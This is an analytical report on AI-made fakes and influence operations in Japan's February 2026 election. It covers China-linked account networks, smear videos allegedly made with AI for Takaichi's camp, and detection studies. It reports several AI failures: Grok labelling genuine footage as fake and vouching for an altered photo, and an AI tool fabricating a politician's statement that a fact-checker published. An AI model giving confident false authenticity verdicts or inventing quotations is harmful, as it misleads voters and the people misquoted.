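The comparison is imperfect because journalists picked the domestic clips for their popularity, and platforms had already deleted some of the China-linked posts. The ChatGPT user reported losing almost 200 accounts within days. Still, the FDD example drew only two likes, and even low engagement counts can overstate how many real people such a network reaches. In the network's American cluster, six accounts with fewer than ten followers each collected hundreds of likes, reposts and replies. FDD found that fake accounts supplied much of this kind of activity to push posts into real users' feeds.

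The networks were also small compared with the ordinary debate about Takaichi. X users mentioned her in 2.55 million posts in the week from 23 January, according to a Kyodo count reported by Bernama. If all 3,000 accounts in the Yomiuri report had each posted or shared ten items about her that week, a high estimate given how little they did, the total would have been 30,000, or about 1 percent of that number. Takaichi's own 65 posts from 27 January to 5 February averaged about 5,200 reposts, according to a Jiji Press analysis carried by Nippon.com.

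OpenAI acknowledged that the operation it found drew limited engagement. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued in the company's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that engagement was the wrong measure, and pointed instead to institutional capacity, meaning the trained staff, accounts and routines that a state can reuse. The ChatGPT user described 300 operators in one province alone, which is a sound reason to keep watching, although the figure comes from the user's own unverified reports. The same reports suggest that this capacity had achieved little. Of more than 50,000 posts by the user's unit on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments.

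The main audience may have been people abroad rather than Japanese voters. The Yomiuri thought the 3,000 accounts were meant partly to damage Japan's reputation abroad, and its later work with Sakana AI reportedly found an emphasis on English posts around the election. Commentators on that report in Yahoo! News' *中国 2月の衆院選時も認知戦か* (2026) suggested the targets were foreign journalists and policy specialists. If so, even a few hundred views could matter if some came from these groups, but the published counts do not show who the viewers were.

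## The allegation that Takaichi's camp made smear videos

The weekly magazine *Shukan Bunshun* has alleged that Takaichi's camp used anonymous accounts against other politicians while anonymous accounts with apparent links to China were attacking her. Takaichi denies the allegation. Her chief secretary has since admitted to an online meeting with the man who says he made the smear videos, but no one has proved that the secretary asked for them.

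### What the magazine alleged

In its first report, published on 29 April 2026, *Bunshun* alleged that Takaichi's publicly funded first secretary and others had made and spread videos defaming rivals in the LDP leadership race of autumn 2025 and the lower house election of February 2026. The videos called Shinjiro Koizumi, then the favorite in the leadership race, "incapable" and a "puppet of hereditary politics", according to *Japan PM Takaichi denies online smear campaign against opponents by her camp* (2026), a Kyodo report in The Star. In the February election, the alleged targets included Katsuya Okada of the CRA.

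The secretary's surname is Kinoshita. Jiji Press gives his first name as Tsuyoshi, while FCCJ's *Dirty tricks* (2026), a cover story in the magazine of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, gives it as Takeshi. Ken Matsui, the 33-year-old head of an IT firm, says he made the videos. He also developed the Sanae Token, a cryptocurrency named after the prime minister.

The allegations about the two contests rest on different evidence, and the case for the leadership race is stronger.

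| | Leadership race, 2025 | Lower house election, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged targets | Koizumi and Yoshimasa Hayashi | CRA candidates, including Okada and Yukio Edano |
| Matsui's account to Kyodo | He made 1,000 to 1,500 videos after a secretary of Takaichi asked for help | About 50 candidates from various parties asked him for help, and he helped about 20 |
| Main documents | None that record a request for smear videos | Emails in which Kinoshita allegedly ordered videos and thanked their maker |
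| Kinoshita's answer | He attended an online meeting but did not ask for smear videos | He has found no such emails and does not recall any |

### Matsui's testimony

Matsui said on YouTube on 18 May that he had been in contact with one of Takaichi's secretaries. He gave a fuller account in a 1 June interview with Kyodo News, published as *Man admits creating videos critical of Japan PM rivals in LDP election* (2026). He said an acquaintance had introduced him to the secretary, and that they discussed social media strategy in an online meeting on 25 September 2025. According to Matsui, the secretary wanted to know how to "reverse" Koizumi's lead. "I proposed that negative videos would be effective," he said. He also said he had worked for free, had instructed the AI to avoid slander and did not think he had broken the law.

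*Bunshun* alleges that Kinoshita commissioned attack videos, but Matsui told Kyodo that he himself had suggested the negative approach. If Matsui is right, Kinoshita's responsibility depends on whether he accepted the proposal and knew what followed.

One reason to take Matsui's account seriously is that he put his name to it even though it exposes him to legal trouble. But he may bear a grudge. According to a column in the tabloid *Nikkan Gendai*, the affair began when another weekly, *Shukan Gendai*, reported a connection between Matsui and Takaichi's office through the Sanae Token, and the office then disowned the token. FCCJ's article reports that some people think Matsui acted on his own initiative, to gain publicity or win favor.

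Two other politicians have responded to reports connecting them with Matsui. Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads the Democratic Party for the People, confirmed that he knew Matsui and had ordered 12 videos for his YouTube program from a company Matsui introduced, but denied asking anyone for smear videos. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor of Akitakata, denied any contact with Matsui, according to J-CAST's *石丸伸二氏、「SNS戦略松井氏からアドバイス」との報道否定* (2026). No one has publicly confirmed Matsui's claim to have helped about 20 candidates in February.

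### Messages, emails and recordings

There is good evidence that Matsui and Kinoshita were in contact, but it does not show what the secretary asked for. Kyodo confirmed that the mobile number Matsui used to reach the secretary was Kinoshita's, according to Global Times. A repost on the Chinese portal Sina, which is a weak source, says Kyodo also checked text messages between the two men. Takaichi's office had confirmed a link between them in a written reply to another magazine.

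*Bunshun* published what it called 67 emails in late May, Global Times reported. In some of the alleged emails, Kinoshita ordered smear videos during the February campaign and thanked their producer, according to Xinhua's *Japanese PM Takaichi submits statement over smear video scandal* (2026). If genuine, the emails would directly connect a secretary on the state payroll with attacks on opposition candidates. Kinoshita's reply, "I have found no such records, nor do I recall any such thing," does not call them forgeries.

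No one outside the magazine is known to have authenticated the emails. An investigator could compare Matsui's copies with those on the mail provider's servers and check the routing data attached to each message. A printout or screenshot doesn't provide the server copies or the routing data, and the secretary can't establish whether the emails are authentic by searching his own records.

On 3 June *Bunshun* released audio that it said was from an online meeting between Matsui and Kinoshita in December 2025. The secretary told Takaichi that the voice "sounds similar to mine, but I cannot be certain" and that someone had edited the remarks into fragments, according to Jiji Press's *Aide Unable to Confirm Voice in Questioned Audio* (2026). It is unclear whether any independent expert has compared the voices or checked the file for cuts.

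A recording from December cannot be of the September meeting at which Matsui says he proposed the videos. If the recording is genuine, it shows that the two men were still in touch after the leadership race, about two months before the general election. It would prove an order for videos only if the words spoken amount to one, and the secretary disputes having said them.

*Bunshun* had published another recording on 1 April, before the video allegations appeared. The headline, preserved in an online archive, presented the audio as proof that Takaichi's office had approved the Sanae Token, a cryptocurrency. Even if the office did approve the token, that would not show that it ordered smear videos.

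### The videos themselves

The main evidence that the leadership-race videos were AI-made is Matsui's own account. He told Kyodo that he had used his own generative AI software and posted the results through about 300 social media accounts. According to FCCJ's article, *Bunshun* described the process as "almost completely automated". Matsui allegedly collected 20 smartphones, set up three Gmail addresses on each and used them to open accounts on X, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. One account per address on each platform would make 240, reasonably close to his figure of 300.

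Matsui's total of 1,000 to 1,500 videos would mean roughly 110 to 170 a day over the nine days between the September meeting and the party vote on 4 October. He said that 70 percent of his videos attacked Koizumi, 10 percent attacked Hayashi and 20 percent praised Takaichi, according to a blogger's summary of *Bunshun*'s reporting, *Takaichi’s Staff Involved in Negative Campaign on TikTok* (2026). The total and the percentages are Matsui's own figures, and nobody is known to have checked them.

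The allegation is hard to check independently because the accounts closed after the leadership race, according to Global Times' summary of the Kyodo interview. There appears to be no published technical analysis of the clips and no reliable count of their views.

The reported content also differs from that of the campaign's deepfakes. The published descriptions include the insults "incapable" and "puppet of hereditary politics" but mention no clip in which Koizumi appears to say something he never said. AI seems to have been used mainly to produce many attacks quickly and cheaply. If Matsui describes the videos correctly, most were therefore closer to AI slop than to deepfakes.

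Less is known about the February videos. According to FCCJ's article, *Bunshun* claimed that they were also AI-generated and attacked Okada and Edano. It is unclear how many videos there were, how they were worded, who saw them, or whether independent copies survive.

### What Takaichi and her office said

Takaichi first answered the allegations in the Diet on 8 May. She said her staff had told her that they had shared no negative information or videos about other candidates, according to Jiji Press' *Japan PM Takaichi Denies Sharing Defamatory Videos on Rivals*. She has maintained that denial since, but her account of contact with Matsui has changed.

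Takaichi first said that neither she nor her secretary was acquainted with Matsui. The phrase she used, quoted by J-CAST as 面識がない, can mean either not knowing someone or never having met them face to face. After Matsui described his online contact with the secretary, she relied on the narrower meaning, telling reporters on 19 May that neither she nor any of her secretaries had ever met him. Asked whether there had been online communication, she said she did not know, according to a transcript from the Prime Minister's Office.

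On 4 June Takaichi told a lower house committee that she had not checked the new audio and did not intend to pay for a subscription to hear it, as News On Japan's *Prime Minister Takaichi Says 'I Won't Become a Paid Member'* reported. The CRA then supplied the recording with *Bunshun*'s permission. The next day, she said the voice on the recording was much higher than her secretary's when he talked to her.

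She also said that day that her office's written reply to the other magazine was factually inaccurate. On 10 June she withdrew that statement and acknowledged that the reply was authentic. She now said the secretary had joined a group online meeting with a company that a trustworthy person had introduced, and had heard about a project for collecting public opinion. On 22 June she admitted the error in writing to an upper house committee, according to *Shimbun Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper.

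These corrections damage her credibility on whether there was contact, but they don't prove the rest of *Bunshun*'s story. She may have repeated what an aide told her, and the aide may have forgotten a short meeting or had reasons to play it down.

Kinoshita's written statement reached the lower house Budget Committee on 22 July, a month after Takaichi promised it. According to Jiji Press's *PM Takaichi’s Secretary Denies Creating Defamatory Videos* (2026), he said he did not clearly remember Matsui but admitted the meeting. He said they had probably discussed Matsui's experience with social media strategy and the state of the leadership race. He denied asking for smear videos and said that no one had explained the Sanae Token to him. He could not confirm whether he had been in touch with Matsui before the February election.

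Since the statement, both men describe a conversation at the September meeting about social media during the leadership race. They disagree about whether it led to an agreement on attack videos.

### The opposition's demands and the later course of the affair

In early June the Constitutional Democrats asked for Kinoshita to appear before an upper house committee, but the LDP preferred that they put their questions to Takaichi, according to *Nikkan Gendai*. On 24 June the CRA, the Democratic Party for the People, Sanseito, the Communists and Team Mirai jointly demanded the secretary's appearance as an unsworn witness, special committee hearings and a debate between party leaders in July. Xinhua's *Japanese opposition parties demand thorough debate on PM's smear video scandal* (2026) reported the demands, citing Jiji Press.

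An unsworn witness cannot be charged with perjury for a false answer, but lawmakers could still have asked Kinoshita follow-up questions, which a written statement does not allow. Takaichi argued on 6 July that a document would help questioners and the public see the full picture, and denied that she was avoiding questions, according to Jiji Press' *PM Takaichi Explains Aide’s Account on Defamatory Video Scandal* (2026).

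Xinhua's *Japan PM faces backlash* (2026) reported a Kyodo poll, published on 21 June, in which 49.7 percent of respondents were dissatisfied with Takaichi's explanation and 38.9 percent found it sufficient. Chinese state media covered the affair eagerly, and Beijing was in open dispute with Takaichi, but Japanese news agencies also reported the poll and the main events.

The written statement did not satisfy the opposition. CRA leader Junya Ogawa said the scandal was far from over, and the party's Akira Nagatsuma again demanded that Kinoshita testify and that the Budget Committee hold a special session on the affair. By September, however, the CRA had lost nearly all its lawmakers.

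Kinoshita was still Takaichi's first secretary when he submitted the statement in July. Her office had told Kyodo that it would not investigate again, and she had told the Diet in June that she had no time to lodge a protest with *Bunshun*. Reports up to late July describe no criminal inquiry, lawsuit or retraction. It is unclear whether any followed by December 2026, or whether Kinoshita resigned or testified.

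### What would be unlawful if the allegations were true

The Public Offices Election Law does not cover a party's vote for its own leader, so its rules on false information and campaign payments would not apply to videos about Koizumi and Hayashi in the leadership race. The general laws on defamation and insult would apply, but prosecutors can bring either charge only if the victim files a complaint. Both men now serve in Takaichi's cabinet, Koizumi as defense minister and Hayashi as internal affairs minister, so a complaint from either would be politically awkward.

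Election law, including its ban on false information meant to defeat a candidate, would apply to the alleged February videos. A video that only called Okada useless probably would not break that ban. A prosecutor would need the clips and would have to show that Kinoshita or someone else in the camp knew what they contained. The law also punishes people who send online campaign messages under a false name or status, which could matter if the accounts posed as real voters.

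Any payment for the videos would raise a separate legal problem. Japanese campaigners are supposed to be volunteers, except in a few jobs where the law permits pay, and payment for other campaign work can count as vote-buying. Nobuo Gohara, a lawyer and former prosecutor, argued in *Nikkan Gendai* that paid advertising videos and smear videos both violate the volunteer principle. Matsui says he made the leadership-race videos for free. It is unclear whether anyone paid for work in February.

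Shuya Nomura, a legal scholar and lawyer, thinks Takaichi's critics are pursuing the wrong point and that the only question left is whether the videos are connected with the Sanae Token, J-CAST reported. Anonymous attacks on a rival can be unpleasant without being illegal, so the two lawyers' disagreement depends partly on unknown facts, especially who paid whom and what the videos contained.

Using AI would not have made the videos unlawful in either contest. Parties submitted the bill requiring labels on AI-made election images and videos to the Diet only on 24 June 2026, according to The Mainichi's *Japan parties submit bill to regulate social media in elections* (2026).

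### Campaign work behind anonymous accounts

If *Bunshun* is right, some of the election's hostile videos came from organized campaigning, not only from independent creators seeking money, attention or amusement. The anonymous creators who drew an estimated 55 percent of views of election-related videos may therefore include contractors working for candidates as well as hobbyists and businesses, and the estimate cannot separate them.

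Suspending advertising payments during campaigns would not affect people who work for free in the hope of political access, or people a campaign pays directly. Platforms would have more success looking for groups of accounts that are created around the same time and post similar clips. Investigators used the same signs to find the China-linked accounts, and a domestic campaign with 300 accounts could look much like a foreign one.

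There is evidence of organized online attacks in Japanese politics besides *Bunshun*'s allegation, and such attacks do not require AI. In September 2025 Koizumi apologized after his camp asked supporters to post comments online, including one that urged him not to lose to a "fake conservative", according to an AFP report in The Star, *Streaming scandal hits frontrunner in Japan PM race* (2025). That case involved people typing suggested comments, while Matsui's alleged system would have let one small company fill hundreds of accounts with video in little more than a week.

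No published evidence connects Matsui or Takaichi's office with the red logo video, the dancing CRA broadcast or the elderly women who praised the prime minister. Those clips helped her or hurt her opponents, but any of her supporters could have made them.

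## Genuine footage called fake, and a study of 3.5 million posts

During the campaign, a candidate posted a video of a large crowd at his rally. Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, flagged it as AI-generated, but The Decoder reported that the footage was authentic.

### The rally crowd

It is unclear who the candidate was, who asked Grok about the video, how widely the wrong answer spread or how anyone verified the footage. The video may have shown a CRA crowd. After the election, a Toyo University team asked voters about five false claims, including one that a video of the audience at a CRA street speech was AI-generated. Nobody has confirmed that the two videos are the same. In results reproduced in the magazine of 明るい選挙推進協会, 11.8 percent of respondents had come across the claim about the CRA audience.

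People also doubted images of Takaichi's crowds, but they didn't always blame AI. Another of the five false claims was that a photograph of people listening to her in the street actually showed the New Year's Eve countdown in Shibuya.

A full square suggests that a candidate is popular, so opponents have a reason to dismiss the footage. Crowd footage is also hard to judge because the faces are small, and compression by a phone or platform can smear them into shapes that look like an AI tool's mistakes.

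X users can get a reply from the chatbot Grok by including "@Grok" in a post. The Yomiuri Shimbun counted 4,700 such posts about the election in January, according to Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election*. Many asked about candidates' records and positions, and many others asked for fact-checks. January included only the first five days of official campaigning, so the total by polling day was presumably higher.

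Grok has made the same mistake elsewhere. In March 2026, during the Iran war, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video from a café to counter rumors that he was dead or injured. Grok reportedly told users that the video was AI-generated or a deepfake, according to the AI Incident Database. Reuters verified where and when it was filmed.

In September 2026, Grok made the opposite mistake, repeatedly identifying an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping as authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture and Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026).

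NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, ran the test in which chatbots often failed to recognize Sora videos as AI-generated without the visible watermark. Grok missed 95 percent of the clips, ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Gemini 78 percent, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's newsletter. With the watermark, Gemini recognized every clip, but the other two still missed some. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact, which began routinely putting claims to chatbots in February 2026, also found that some accepted AI-generated political banners as real. It concluded that chatbots are not a foolproof way to check claims, especially in breaking news.

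A chatbot's answer can also depend on what other people have already published. EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* describes a case in which viewers suspected that a video of Donald Trump was a deepfake. Grok first suggested that it could be fake, but changed its answer after Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, attributed the oddities to "morph cuts", an editing technique that smooths the join between two clips. A local candidate's rally video is unlikely to get an expert analysis before polling day.

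To show that the footage is genuine, the campaign can give a newsroom the original phone file, which records the time and device. Other people in the crowd will probably have filmed the same speech from other angles, and a reporter can match the buildings in the background to a map. These checks take hours or days, while Grok replies almost at once.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in their work on deepfakes, including the article *Deep Fakes* (2019). They argued that once people know how convincing fake video can be, a liar can more plausibly dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The dividend is whatever the liar gains from doing so, such as keeping supporters who would otherwise have left. They also pointed out that teaching the public about deepfakes makes these false denials more believable.

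The Decoder uses the term for the Grok error, but it doesn't quite fit. Nobody had to lie for the chatbot to make a mistake, and the person it harmed was telling the truth. The term would fit an opponent who knew the crowd was real and still repeated Grok's answer.

Trump provides closer examples. He claimed that authentic photographs of a Kamala Harris rally were AI-manipulated. Crouse reports in *Trump Blames AI for Video His Staff Says Is Real* that he also blamed AI for a video his own staff said was real. Other cases are harder to classify. Before Nepal's election in March 2026, a video appeared to show Balendra Shah, a former mayor of Kathmandu, shoving a member of his own party. Shah said it was AI-generated, but as of late January experts had apparently not determined whether he was right.

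Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain by falsely calling real stories fake in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults were shown reports of real political scandals, after which the politician either falsely called the story misinformation, apologized or didn't respond. The false claim raised support for the politician and worked better than apologizing or staying silent. But it worked mainly against written reports and was largely ineffective against video.

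That last result is reassuring, but it may not hold for this election. The researchers ran the experiments before today's video generators were widely available, when most people had more reason to trust what they saw. The participants were also Americans answering a survey, and Japanese voters in the middle of a campaign might react differently.

The dispute over *Shukan Bunshun*'s recording shows why the dividend is hard to identify in a real case. Takaichi's secretary's answer could have been an honest response to a doctored recording or a dishonest response to a genuine one. He did not blame AI, and no clear case has emerged of a Japanese politician using AI as a false excuse during the February campaign.

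### Why a good detector raises many false alarms

When AI-made posts are rare, a detection tool can classify most posts correctly and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Even a small error rate among the many other posts can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

As an invented example, suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 election posts are AI-made, and that a detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

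- Of the 200 AI-made posts, the detector flags 180.
- Of the 9,800 other posts, it wrongly flags 490.
- It therefore raises 670 alarms, of which 180 are correct, or about 27 percent.

In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are AI-made, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

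Reducing false alarms matters far more than catching more of the AI-made posts. Even a detector that caught all 200 would be right in only 29 percent of its alarms if it still wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other posts.

| Other posts wrongly flagged | Total alarms | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 670 | 180 | 27 percent |
| 1 percent | 278 | 180 | 65 percent |
| 0.1 percent | About 190 | 180 | 95 percent |

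This is why a detector's advertised accuracy can mislead. Furuta reports that the company Pangram claims 99.96 percent accuracy on 1,200 AI-generated images. This test measures how many AI-generated images the tool catches, but not how many real photographs it would wrongly flag. One mistake in 1,200 would give 99.92 percent, so Pangram must have calculated its figure in some other way. Heavy cropping can also distort the tool's results.

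But people usually ask Grok about posts that already look suspicious, which are probably fake more often than random posts are. If half the videos were AI-made, about 95 percent of the alarms from the detector in the example would be correct. In political arguments, however, people also ask about genuine videos that they would prefer to be fake, which lowers the share of fakes among the videos they ask about.

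The same arithmetic affects anyone who tries to count fakes. The detector in the example flags 6.7 percent of all posts when only 2 percent are AI-made, so a researcher who counted every flagged post as AI-made would overstate their share more than threefold. Among 3.5 million posts, the detector would wrongly flag about 172,000.

### What watermarks and metadata can establish

Watermarks and metadata avoid part of this problem because they record something about how a file was made. A visible watermark appears in the picture itself, such as a tool's logo. Metadata is stored alongside the picture and, for a photograph, can include the date, the camera and the editing history.

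GMO Brand Security and NABLAS looked for both in their study of election posts and found that much of the metadata was missing. Platforms usually re-encode uploaded videos into new files that play well on different devices, and these files often lack the original metadata. The two companies recommend that platforms keep this information in a form that others can check later, even if they don't publish all of it.

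A visible watermark survives re-encoding because it is part of the picture. The two firms concluded that it was the most accurate sign of AI content currently available, and that both people and software can read it. But they found more watermarks than they had expected, and many had nothing to do with AI, because news organizations, production companies, platforms and individuals also mark their material. Anyone counting AI content has to distinguish an AI tool's logo from a broadcaster's, and allow for people who crop the logo out.

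Invisible watermarks are harder to remove. Google designed its invisible watermark, SynthID, to survive cropping, filters and compression. Furuta notes that Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, eight months after the election. The detector covers images and video from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. OpenAI didn't announce that it was adopting SynthID until May 2026, so a picture made with ChatGPT during the February campaign probably wouldn't contain the watermark.

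A negative result therefore doesn't prove that an image is real, since the image may come from a tool that doesn't use SynthID. A positive result can also mislead. On the night of the American midterm elections in November 2026, Olivia Reingold, a reporter for *The Free Press*, posted a photograph that she said she had taken at a Democratic event in Michigan. It showed a woman's feet and a handbag, and a fashion reporter noticed that the bag didn't match any real Chanel model. SynthID's detector indicated that someone had created or edited the picture with an OpenAI tool, and Pangram's tool gave a similar result.

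Reingold said she had used ChatGPT only to brighten and sharpen the photograph. Craig Silverman of the newsletter *Indicator* compared the versions and found that ChatGPT had also distorted the image, but he questioned whether "AI-generated" was an accurate label. SynthID's detector correctly detected that an OpenAI tool had altered the file, but it couldn't show how much had changed. A candidate who used ChatGPT to brighten a dark photograph of a real crowd could face the same accusation.

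### The GMO–NABLAS study

GMO Brand Security and NABLAS carried out the largest published count of posts from the election. They collected 3,518,661 posts, including reposts and quote posts, from X, TikTok and Facebook between 27 January, when official campaigning opened, and 7 February, the day before the vote. They searched for 1,391 keywords, including the names of parties and candidates.

The firms first used software to look for visible watermarks and metadata. NABLAS then used AI to look for signs of generation, similarities to existing material and details that didn't fit together. They treated the AI results only as supporting evidence, because they found that interpreting a clip often required a person to read the surrounding posts.

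The main findings were:

- They detected no conspicuous rise in posts with AI-made fake videos or images during the campaign.
- The share of items that carried a watermark from generative AI rose to at most 1.46 times its earlier level.
- On X and Facebook, posts with AI-generated images or video tended to spread more readily.
- Outsiders could not accurately identify AI fakes with current technology.

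The first two findings are compatible because they concern different things. For example, a party's AI-made illustration of its tax policy would add to the watermark count but would not be a fake. The 1.46-fold rise is also hard to interpret without the starting level, because it could mean a change from 1 percent to 1.46 percent or from 10 percent to 14.6 percent.

The way the firms calculated the rise makes it look larger than the overall trend. For each platform, they compared all 55 pairs of days from 28 January to 7 February and selected the pair with the greatest relative increase. Even if the share only varied at random, some later day would almost certainly be higher than an earlier one. A change from 0.8 percent on one day to 1.17 percent on a later one would produce the 1.46-fold increase. The figure is therefore best read as a fairly modest upper limit on growth in the watermarked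 share.

Reposts also affect the results. If 20 of 1,000 original posts are AI-made, and each of those gets eight reposts while each of the others gets four, the AI share is 2 percent of the originals but 3.5 percent of originals and reposts combined. Including reposts gives a better idea of what users might have come across, but a single popular AI-made clip can raise the figure for a day or two.

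The study found that AI posts spread more readily, but the use of AI may not be the reason. Posts with pictures may do better than plain text whether or not they use AI, and accounts with many followers may have used AI more often. A fair test would compare AI-made videos with ordinary videos from accounts of similar size.

### What the study missed

The study's most important omission is YouTube, where election videos drew about 2.8 billion views. The study could not have counted the channel of AI-generated grandmothers, which was on YouTube.

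The study could miss fakes even on the three platforms it covered. Its watermark count left out clips without a visible watermark, and anyone trying to deceive voters had good reason to remove the mark. A post that named no party or candidate might not match any of the keywords. The firms also acknowledged that users may have deleted or hidden some posts before collection.

These gaps matter most if they changed during the campaign. If makers removed watermarks at the same rate throughout, the study would undercount AI posts but could still describe the trend fairly well. If more makers began removing watermarks as polling day approached, the study's count could stay flat while the number of fakes rose.

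The study also counts posts rather than views. The fake CRA broadcast that drew 1.6 million views on X would count as one post plus its reposts and quotes, if the text matched a keyword. A few such clips could reach a large share of voters while barely changing the total of 3.5 million.

Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject. GMO Brand Security protects companies' brands, domain names and intellectual property. NABLAS, together with the telecommunications company NTT East, exhibited at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' March 2026 event on technology against false information. The firms say in GMO Brand Security's *Social Media Research Report on the February 2026 General Election* that GMO joined the study because it was interested in authenticity and NABLAS joined to test the limits of detection.

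According to GMO Brand Security's *Cooperation with Nippon TV’s “news every.”*, Nippon TV used the data in a news program on 13 February, six days after collection ended.

But a company selling protection against fakes would benefit more from alarming results. That makes the study's main findings, that fakes had not conspicuously increased and that technology could not reliably identify them, more believable. Its advice that companies and news organizations should get official account badges deserves more caution, because it closely matches GMO's business of helping clients prove they are genuine.

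### Was it a flood?

The Decoder's description of a "flood" could mean that fakes increased suddenly, that they made up a large share of posts or that many people saw them. The GMO–NABLAS study is fairly good evidence against a sudden increase on X, TikTok and Facebook during the campaign. It is weaker evidence about the share of posts that were fake, because it could not count unmarked fakes, and it doesn't measure how many people saw them. The firms cautioned that their figures were not meant as a quantitative assessment of the online environment.

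The study also has no baseline from before 27 January. If AI fakes had already become common by then, a steady level over the next twelve days would hide the earlier increase. Furuta, who also used a Japanese word for "flood" in the headline of his June article, was looking at a longer period, using the increase in AI-related fact-checks since the July 2025 election. AI fakes could easily have become more common between the two elections without increasing much during the second campaign. But February's 16 AI-related fact-checks are a small number to call a "flood", and fact-checkers may have been looking harder for AI by then.

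Newspapers elsewhere have used similar language for small numbers. Before Bangladesh's election, also in February 2026, the *Daily Star* described an "onslaught" of AI content after finding 97 items on Facebook in a month, from 11 pages, six accounts and two groups. That is a tiny part of what Bangladeshis post in a month, but a voter who repeatedly sees the most popular items could still feel surrounded by them. One AI-made video on Facebook in the same campaign passed a million views. In it, a woman accused a politician of taking money for a disability benefit she never received.

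There is better evidence of a flood of AI content in American political advertising. Furuta cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which identified 289 political ads that used AI in the 2026 campaign, with more than $187 million spent on them. It had found less than $50,000 in such spending for the whole 2024 election cycle. The 2026 figure is probably too low because many advertisers didn't disclose their use of AI. The two totals allow a comparison between elections, though spending doesn't measure deception.

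No comparable figures exist for Japan. The available evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a few AI-made clips reached very large audiences while AI fakes as a whole did not visibly surge on the three platforms studied. Repeating the same searches for Japan's next nationwide local elections in spring 2027, with YouTube included and collection starting several weeks before the campaign, would give a much better measure of how fast the fakes are increasing.

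## The Japan Fact-check Center's work and its own AI error

The Japan Fact-check Center (JFC) published 25 fact-checks and six explainers about the February election. In one article, JFC editor-in-chief Daisuke Furuta attributed an AI-fabricated statement to an opposition politician. The article appeared three days before the vote, and the JFC did not correct it until late June.

### A small newsroom funded by platforms

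The JFC grew out of a government study group's 2020 call for private efforts against false information. The members of its parent, the Safer Internet Association, include NEC, Mercari and LY Corporation, which owns Yahoo! Japan and Line, according to Japan Fact-check Center's *Structure of JFC*. LY Corporation also funds the JFC directly, as do Meta and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The JFC's articles are free, and it earns little from advertising or from selling them to news sites.

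The accounts that the Japan Fact-check Center has published show how much it depends on these three companies.

| Year to March | Income | Platform grants | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from October 2022) | 124.0 million yen | 123.9 million yen | 36.5 million yen |
| 2024 | 83.5 million yen | 82.7 million yen | 70.1 million yen |
| 2025 | 50.2 million yen | 45.2 million yen | 62.0 million yen |

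The JFC covered its most recent annual deficit with money left over from the year before. It has warned that it might have to stop work within months if even one platform withdrew its support. A fact-checking center at Seoul National University stopped work after losing a platform's support.

The JFC's main funder, Google, owns YouTube, so it has a stake in how people judge the problem of false election videos. The editors choose what to check without instructions from the association, and an audit committee looks for conflicts of interest with sponsors. The conflict matters more when the JFC comments on platforms' policies than when it checks a politician's quotation.

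The Japan Fact-check Center had two full-time staff, according to its 2025 activity report, *JFC活動報告*. Its website lists Furuta, Ayako Nezu and Kamome Fujimori as editors. Paid student interns and researchers from the parent association also help. A steering committee of outside experts reviews the work and can recommend that the association dismiss the editor-in-chief. One member is Maiko Ichihara, who studied Russia-aligned accounts around the 2025 upper house election.

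### What the editors choose to check

When choosing a claim, the editors weigh how many people it affects, how serious the effects could be, and how close the subject is to readers' lives. For the first, they look at shares and views, and they take tips through the messaging app Line and other channels. They also use Meltwater, a social media analysis tool. In August 2026 the JFC used it to search for posts calling an explosion at a shopping mall in Kumamoto a terrorist attack, and found about 9,900.

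The JFC checks facts but not opinions. It gives the example of someone who sees clouds, expects rain and decides to take an umbrella. An editor can check whether there are clouds, but the rest is prediction and judgment. The JFC rates each claim it checks as accurate, almost accurate, baseless, inaccurate or false. "Inaccurate" also covers claims that are partly true but misleading.

Critics often accuse the Japan Fact-check Center (JFC) of choosing its targets to suit its politics. Many conclude that Furuta must oppose the LDP because he used to work for the *Asahi Shimbun*, a liberal newspaper. Others call the JFC the LDP's dog. Furuta answered with figures in the JFC's activity report. Of more than 600 fact-checks published by February 2025, 151 concerned politics, and the largest group of these debunked false rumors about LDP politicians. He argued that such rumors had become more common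 because the ruling party attracts attention.

These figures make a crude anti-LDP bias unlikely, but they cannot show that the selection is fair. Judging fairness would require knowing how many false claims about each party were circulating, including those the editors passed over. The accusation also contributed directly to the February error, because Furuta went back to the AI tool while trying to make an article look more balanced.

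### The election output

The JFC, which has very few staff, produced 25 of the 96 fact-checks, or about a quarter. Other fact-checking organizations and major media produced the remaining 71, according to Furuta's slides. The JFC checked false claims about candidates and parties, unsupported allegations of election fraud, and statements by candidates.

Furuta's published totals do not show how many of the 16 checks on apparently AI-generated material the JFC did itself. One of the JFC's six explainers also dealt with AI-made fakes.

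### From a viral post to a verdict

One ordinary check concerned a video of Takaichi, 3 minutes and 17 seconds long, that an X user posted on 13 November 2026 with an alarmed caption about the abolition of pensions. The JFC decided to check it because the post had spread widely and the replies were divided. Some people asked where she had said that, while others seemed to believe it.

The post paired genuine footage with a false caption and did not use AI. The video carried the mark of the Cabinet's public relations office and a caption naming the government's economic and fiscal council. In it, Takaichi talked about the budget, AI and cybersecurity, and never used the word "pension". The JFC rated the claim false on 17 November, by which time the post had more than 8.2 million views and 12,000 reposts.

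Four other checks from autumn 2026 give an idea of the usual pace. The dates and figures come from the JFC's article on the Saitama poster and from summaries on its website.

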